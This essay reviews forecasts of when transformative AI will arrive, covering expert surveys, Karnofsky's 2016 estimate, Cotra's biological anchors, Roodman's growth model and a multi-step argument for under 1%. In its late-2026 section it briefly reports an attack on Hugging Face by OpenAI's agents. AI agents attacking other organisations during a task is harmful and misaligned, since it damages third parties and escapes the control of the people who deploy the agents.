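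More recently, experts have tended to underestimate progress. In a 2009 survey at an AGI conference, 21 people gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, but language models were passing much harder exams by 2023. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays in 2026, but it did so about three years earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake in 2026. In April, the best AI systems had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this task length would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which meant that most of the year's expected progress had happened in under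 three weeks.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, had been solved at the time. In November 2026, thezvi reported that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof stands, AI reached the milestone 14 years before the deadline. Such an early success would suggest that the experts were too cautious, although the event happening doesn't by itself make a 60% forecast wrong.

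These examples mostly involve tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Experts could underestimate progress on such tests and still be right about when AI will be able to do whole jobs. But if they make similar errors on other tasks, AI will reach that point earlier than the surveys suggest. Murphy and colleagues found that the panel expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies did. The company heads know more about unreleased systems, but they also need to sell products and impress investors.

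The surveys are good evidence that human-level AI within the next few decades is a mainstream expectation among experts. They can't show whether 2035 is more realistic than 2060, because rewording the question can shift the answer by more than 25 years.

### What "never" answers reveal about a barrier

Few surveyed experts think human-level AI is impossible. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9% did. People who hold this view might be less likely to work on AI or to answer a survey about it. But even if they were a quarter as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up 14% of the people Cybernews tried to reach.

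This is some evidence against a limit in principle, because AI researchers would probably notice many kinds of technical obstacle before the public did. It is much weaker evidence against obstacles that nobody has encountered yet. If AI were going to stall in ten years for a reason no one has thought of, today's researchers would still give the same answers.

Knowing how to train a neural network is little help in predicting a lasting ban or a collapse of civilization. When survey respondents are told to assume there will be no major disruption, their forecasts leave out such events entirely.

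The surveys offer even less evidence about a barrier between human-level AI and superintelligence. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI. The other 50% covers both slow progress and a permanent stop, and Müller and Bostrom didn't ask respondents to divide it between the two.

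## Open Philanthropy's estimate for the next twenty years

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, wanted to know whether AI might transform the world soon enough to justify this. He looked at the expert surveys, decided he couldn't rely on them, and estimated for himself that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

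### What the estimate claims

Karnofsky was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust. He was highly confident that such an investigation would put it at 1% or more.

A 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036 leaves a 90% chance that it doesn't. If the yearly chance were constant, 10% in twenty years would be about 0.5% a year, and the total wouldn't reach 50% for more than 130 years. Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum, so he may have thought the true chance was higher, but he didn't claim that arrival by 2036 was likely.

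The estimate is also compatible with a high probability that AI never arrives. Someone who gave a 60% chance to a lasting barrier could still accept the estimate if they thought that, without such a barrier, AI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2036 (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1).

If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, that will hardly count against Karnofsky's estimate. The chance of that outcome is 90% under a 10% estimate and 99% under a 1% estimate, so it barely helps us choose between them. Arrival by 2036 would be much more informative, because it is ten times as likely under the 10% estimate as under the 1% estimate.

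AI would count as having arrived if it passed any of Karnofsky's three tests: doing the science behind a technology that drives a revolution, doing most paid work at roughly human cost, or driving such a revolution itself. Open Philanthropy later explained that most people underestimated how big a change it had in mind, perhaps because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. It added that by 1810 the industrial revolution may have been practically certain to transform the world, although most of the change was still to come, and that developments in AI might similarly make a transformation practically certain decades before people felt most of its effects.

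### Surveys, trends and a list of unsolved problems

Karnofsky thought the most useful survey was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited AI researchers. Their median date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024, and their mean date was 2034. Both dates fell within his twenty years, and he considered that milestone harder to reach than transformative AI in most respects. But he put little weight on such off-the-cuff answers, or on individual sceptics such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some kinds of AI might be centuries away, but he couldn't find a systematic argument for it.

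Trends in computing were even less help. People had tried to estimate when an affordable computer would match a brain's processing power, and Karnofsky thought this might already have happened by 2016. But a powerful enough computer is useless for this purpose until somebody knows what program to run on it.

Karnofsky's main argument was about how many discoveries were still missing. If reading scientific papers, designing experiments and writing up results each need a different kind of algorithm, researchers have an enormous number of separate problems to solve. If the brain instead uses a few general methods for nearly everything, a few breakthroughs might be enough. He thought both views fitted what was known about brains and AI, but recent progress had somewhat supported the more optimistic one.

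That progress came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. In a standard image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. The error rate for transcribing a set of recorded phone conversations fell from about 24% to 8% in four years. Similar methods learned to play dozens of Atari games without being adjusted for each one, and helped beat one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might produce transformative AI.

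To judge how plausible this was, Karnofsky relied mostly on three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI couldn't. The list wasn't obviously long, and some of the problems might share a solution. None clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or a better understanding of the brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where people could already name several steps that would be slow. Combining the researchers' opinions gave a chance of 10% or more within twenty years.

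As Karnofsky acknowledged, the list could include only problems that these six people had thought of, so it was weak evidence about obstacles that nobody had yet noticed. He also said that one listed problem, unsupervised learning (learning from data that no person has labelled), might be very difficult and slow progress dramatically. Language models have since learned a great deal from unlabelled text, so at least this problem didn't hold the field up for long.

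### Private conversations among friends

Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends of Karnofsky's and early in their careers. He wrote that they weren't a representative sample of AI researchers and that relying on their opinions was risky. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, so they were evidently willing to stake their careers on rapid progress. That could mean they had better foresight than most researchers or that they were unusually enthusiastic, and we can't tell which from their opinions in 2016.

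Outsiders had no good way to check Karnofsky's estimate, which he said came from a large number of undocumented conversations. He didn't expect the post to convince many readers. People could check what he said about surveys and trends, but he didn't think this evidence justified his estimate on its own. He relied mostly on a list of open problems that he hadn't published. He thought readers could come to share his view of the list only by becoming experts or building trusted relationships with experts. He had also discussed his conclusions in confidence with many other AI researchers, and saw few signs that the researchers found his conclusions clearly unreasonable.

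The secrecy may have continued. In the comments on Yudkowsky's forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), an anonymous reader recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously, but asked for secrecy because they feared that openness would attract others to AI without persuading them of the danger. This is only one person's memory, but if it is accurate, the people who expected AI soonest were keeping their reasons from people who might have corrected them.

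Karnofsky's conclusion also contains a tension. He wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the chance and that trying might be entirely futile, but also that he could find no solid justification for going below 10%. If no estimate has a solid basis, the lack of one for 5% doesn't support choosing 10% instead.

He answered that the investigation could easily have come out differently. If the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given lower odds, he would have lowered his estimate. He also gave a 5% chance or less to other developments that might seem about as likely to someone who hadn't looked into them, such as stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat within twenty years, or a pill that worked extremely well against many kinds of cancer. So he didn't assign 10% to everything he couldn't rule out. But this doesn't make the estimate any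 easier to check, because the reasons for treating AI differently still came mostly from his friends.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Over the next few years, Open Philanthropy published long technical reports that outsiders could examine. The most influential was a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, one of its analysts. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra made several guesses by comparison with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all animals throughout evolution, and averaged them with different weights.
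2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how quickly computing power will get cheaper.
4. Estimate how much somebody will be willing to spend on training one system.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the amount that somebody can buy catches up with the amount required. If growth is steady, the wait is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth),

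where the gap is how many times larger the required amount is than the largest amount used so far. The growth figure multiplies the increase in computing power by the improvement in algorithms.

In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had decided that AI could be transformative with fewer abilities than she had assumed, and that developers might be able to train it on shorter tasks, which takes less computing power. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast. Possible regulation and the huge investments required were reasons for a later date.

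Cotra's new figures imply a yearly chance of about 2% until 2030, 4.4% from 2030 to 2036, and 3.4% from 2036 to 2050. She said she had changed her mind mostly by thinking and talking to people, and less because of events. Her estimate for 2036 had therefore more than doubled, from 15% to 35%, on much the same evidence, so the precise figures deserve little trust.

### How well the anchors have held up

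In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with seeing that more computing power would drive progress and that people could measure it fairly smoothly. She was also close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper.

Cotra's large mistake was to assume that algorithms would become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated that they become three times as efficient. Her main source was a study of AlexNet, the neural network that made the breakthrough in labelling photographs in 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with about a 44th of the computing power, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim at it directly, as they can at a narrow test like labelling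 photographs. Later research suggested that she should have assumed faster progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and algorithms improve much faster on the hardest tasks. Cotra had warned in the report that she had done very little research on this part.

In the model, AI improved 3.6-fold a year overall, but it actually improved 10.7-fold. Suppose the gap in 2020 was a factor of 10^12, roughly the scale of the distances in her report. At 3.6-fold a year, AI closes the gap in about 22 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold, it closes the gap in under 12 years, around 2032.

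Cotra's full model was more complicated but just as sensitive to this number. In 2023 Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version in 2025, he got 2030. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to a date that early, partly because she had entered important quantities as single numbers instead of ranges.

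Alexander concludes that the framework was good but one bad input made the answer wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues, more harshly, that the anchors never had any connection to reality. Over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor takes place in nematodes, tiny worms, and nobody has explained why the number of worm neurons should determine how hard AI is to build. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. But a stable average can still be wrong. The 2026 post compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth after allowing for both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens who share their advanced technology. A prime minister would have reason to doubt the rest of that forecast even if the two cancelled out.

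The two reviews also disagree about whether Cotra missed a change in how AI works. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected that researchers would find a new approach long before the 2050s, making her calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks none has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* cites test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor, but GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still much better. One commenter replied that test-time compute gave AI about two years of nearly free progress, but that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

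Test-time compute seems too small a change to decide whether the model holds up. The model's main weakness is its first step, estimating how much computing power transformative AI requires, because nobody can check that estimate until somebody builds it. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices have passed a real test, but her anchors are still untested, and the corrected date of 2030 is only as good as they are. That date also assumes that growth continues. In the simplified version, if growth fell from 10.7-fold to 1.4-fold a year in 2030, the rest of the gap wouldn't close until about 2042.

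### Roodman's model and the burden of proof

Many people feel that any forecast that transformative AI will arrive this century is too wild to believe without extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tries to work out how much evidence such a forecast needs.

One reason for suspicion is that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, while AI that automated science might make it grow by 100% a year. The economist David Roodman, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, looked back thousands of years and found that growth has mostly sped up. This may be because a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger still. With this feedback, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. If the first took 1,000 years and each later one took half as long as the last, an unlimited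 number of doublings would fit into 2,000 years. Real economies would hit some limit first, but extending Roodman's trend gives explosive growth, above 30% a year, starting sometime between 2043 and 2065.

This is poor evidence for a date. Growth stopped accelerating about 200 years ago, and Karnofsky has to assume the interruption is temporary. The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population in 2026 had the same shape, and it failed when population growth slowed. Karnofsky uses Roodman's dates to argue that growth hasn't always been steady, so a sudden acceleration wouldn't be as unprecedented as it seems. He doesn't treat them as a forecast. A companion report found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

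Another objection is that we are unlikely to be living in the most important century in history. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that we are. But if humanity's future is as long as its past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so a century picked at random has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random one. The economy has grown more in the past 200 years than in all earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. Facts like these make the present unusual, but many of them would be equally true if AI were still 300 years away.

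He also considers the complaint that experts have always promised that AI would arrive soon. He accepts that they were too optimistic from 1956 to about 1973, and wrote in 2016 that he would quite possibly have believed them. But he found little sign that experts repeated the mistake afterwards. The excitement of the early 1980s was more about useful commercial programs than human-level AI.

### Karnofsky's 2021 figures

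Karnofsky combined these reports into a new estimate in a companion essay, *AI Timelines* (2021). By then he defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and he mainly had in mind systems that could automate all the human work behind scientific progress.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
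| Cotra's anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's calculation from past effort | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 had hardly changed in five years, but he now had public arguments for it. He didn't divide the remaining third of his probability between arrival after 2100 and "never".

The estimates in the table are not fully independent because Open Philanthropy produced both Cotra's and Davidson's reports, as Karnofsky pointed out, though it paid outside experts to review them. He also acknowledged that no field of experts existed to confirm or reject his conclusions. He thought relying only on AI researchers, who know how to build systems, would be like asking solar panel companies to forecast climate change.

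He argued against waiting for such a field to develop, because that might take decades and AI might arrive sooner. That is a good reason to prepare for transformative AI, but it doesn't make his probabilities more accurate.

### The case for less than 1%

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest to challenge its views on AI. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), breaks the arrival of transformative AGI into ten steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have succeeded.

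| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
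| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders stress that the contest set a high standard, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. Karnofsky's tests are easier to pass. An AI that could do a scientist's work might need no robots and far fewer chips, and without those two steps the same figures give about 1.4%. Also removing the cost limit raises this to about 9% by 2043, close to Karnofsky's minimum for 2036. But removing the limit entirely goes too far, because an AI scientist that cost millions of dollars an hour would do very little science. The different definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

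Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. They say, for instance, that their 46% chance for chip production would otherwise be far lower. They anticipated the common objection that multiplying many probabilities will make almost anything look impossible. Multiplying the steps' separate chances would give too low a total if the steps tend to succeed together.

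A commenter on the forum where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted their essay pointed out a subtler problem. The steps treat each requirement as a fixed threshold, but a big success on one can make up for a shortfall on another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap chips. The commenter compared this to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The sum has a 50% chance of being above its own average, but the chance that all five numbers are above average is 1/2^5, or about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that conditional probabilities deal with this too. They do if people estimate them correctly, but it is very hard to imagine four unlikely successes and then judge the fifth as though the first four had really happened.

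Small errors in the steps also multiply. If each of the ten steps is only half as likely to fail as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, the combined probability rises from 0.4% to 12%.

Another reader noticed that the list includes events that could derail AI but none that could put it back on track, such as an international race or an investment boom. Adding three of these, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, raises the total to about 14%. One of the two authors agreed that including them was "very reasonable" and gave much higher numbers. The reader admitted that getting back on track would be harder if AI were decades behind schedule, but even a 1% chance for each event would bring the total to about 3%.

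There is also a real disagreement about how AI learns. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave fast learning only a 40% chance because AI can't practise most physical tasks in a perfect simulation, as it can with Go. Self-driving cars have needed millions of miles on real roads, while teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours. According to the forum reply, people learn most physical skills within ten years, and thousands of copies of an AI could practise at once and share what they learned. The reply's other argument is that AI could automate research first and then use that research to solve the physical problems. This argument matters most for Karnofsky's estimate because automating research is enough to pass one of his tests.

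### The three tests in late 2026

By late 2026, half of Karnofsky's twenty years were over, and AI had not yet passed any of his three tests. Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

AI has come closest to doing the work of scientists. It has solved mathematics problems that almost no human can, and a mathematician working with Claude may have proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the test requires AI to perform every necessary function of the scientists without human help. METR's longest reliable time horizon is about 16 hours, or two working days, at a 50% success rate, while a research project can take years. Anthropic's staff say Claude makes them several times as productive, which implies they still do part of the work. Even a system that could do everything might be hard to recognise, because people would have to wait to see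 whether the technology it developed changed the world.

AI is further from being able to do most paid work. The leading AI companies earn a little over $100 billion a year, about a thousandth of the world's economic output, while half of all wages is tens of trillions. Low revenue doesn't settle the question, because Karnofsky asked what AI *could* do at the same cost as human workers, and businesses take time to adopt new tools. *My AI Opinions* (2026), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, says personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and guesses that AI will take ten. Better evidence is that most of the world's jobs involve physical work, which AI still does badly, or long and messy projects whose results are hard to check. An AI without a body might still meet Karnofsky's standard by doing the work that earns more than half of all *wages*, since office work tends to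 pay better.

No AI-based technology, including surveillance and autonomous weaponry, has driven a change like the industrial revolution. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was alarming, but it disrupted only companies.

If the yearly chance had stayed at the 0.5% that Karnofsky's minimum implies, the chance of transformative AI in the remaining nine and a half years would be only about 5%. Recent progress is a strong reason for a higher estimate, and forecasters have given higher ones. 80,000 Hours' rough odds add up to 70% for AI with transformative effects before 2036, assuming no major pause, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about 35% for something similar by 2040. Ten percent now looks like a cautious minimum. But much of the progress behind the higher figures has been on tasks that a computer can check, and AI will need to do much more than those tasks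 to pass any of Karnofsky's tests.
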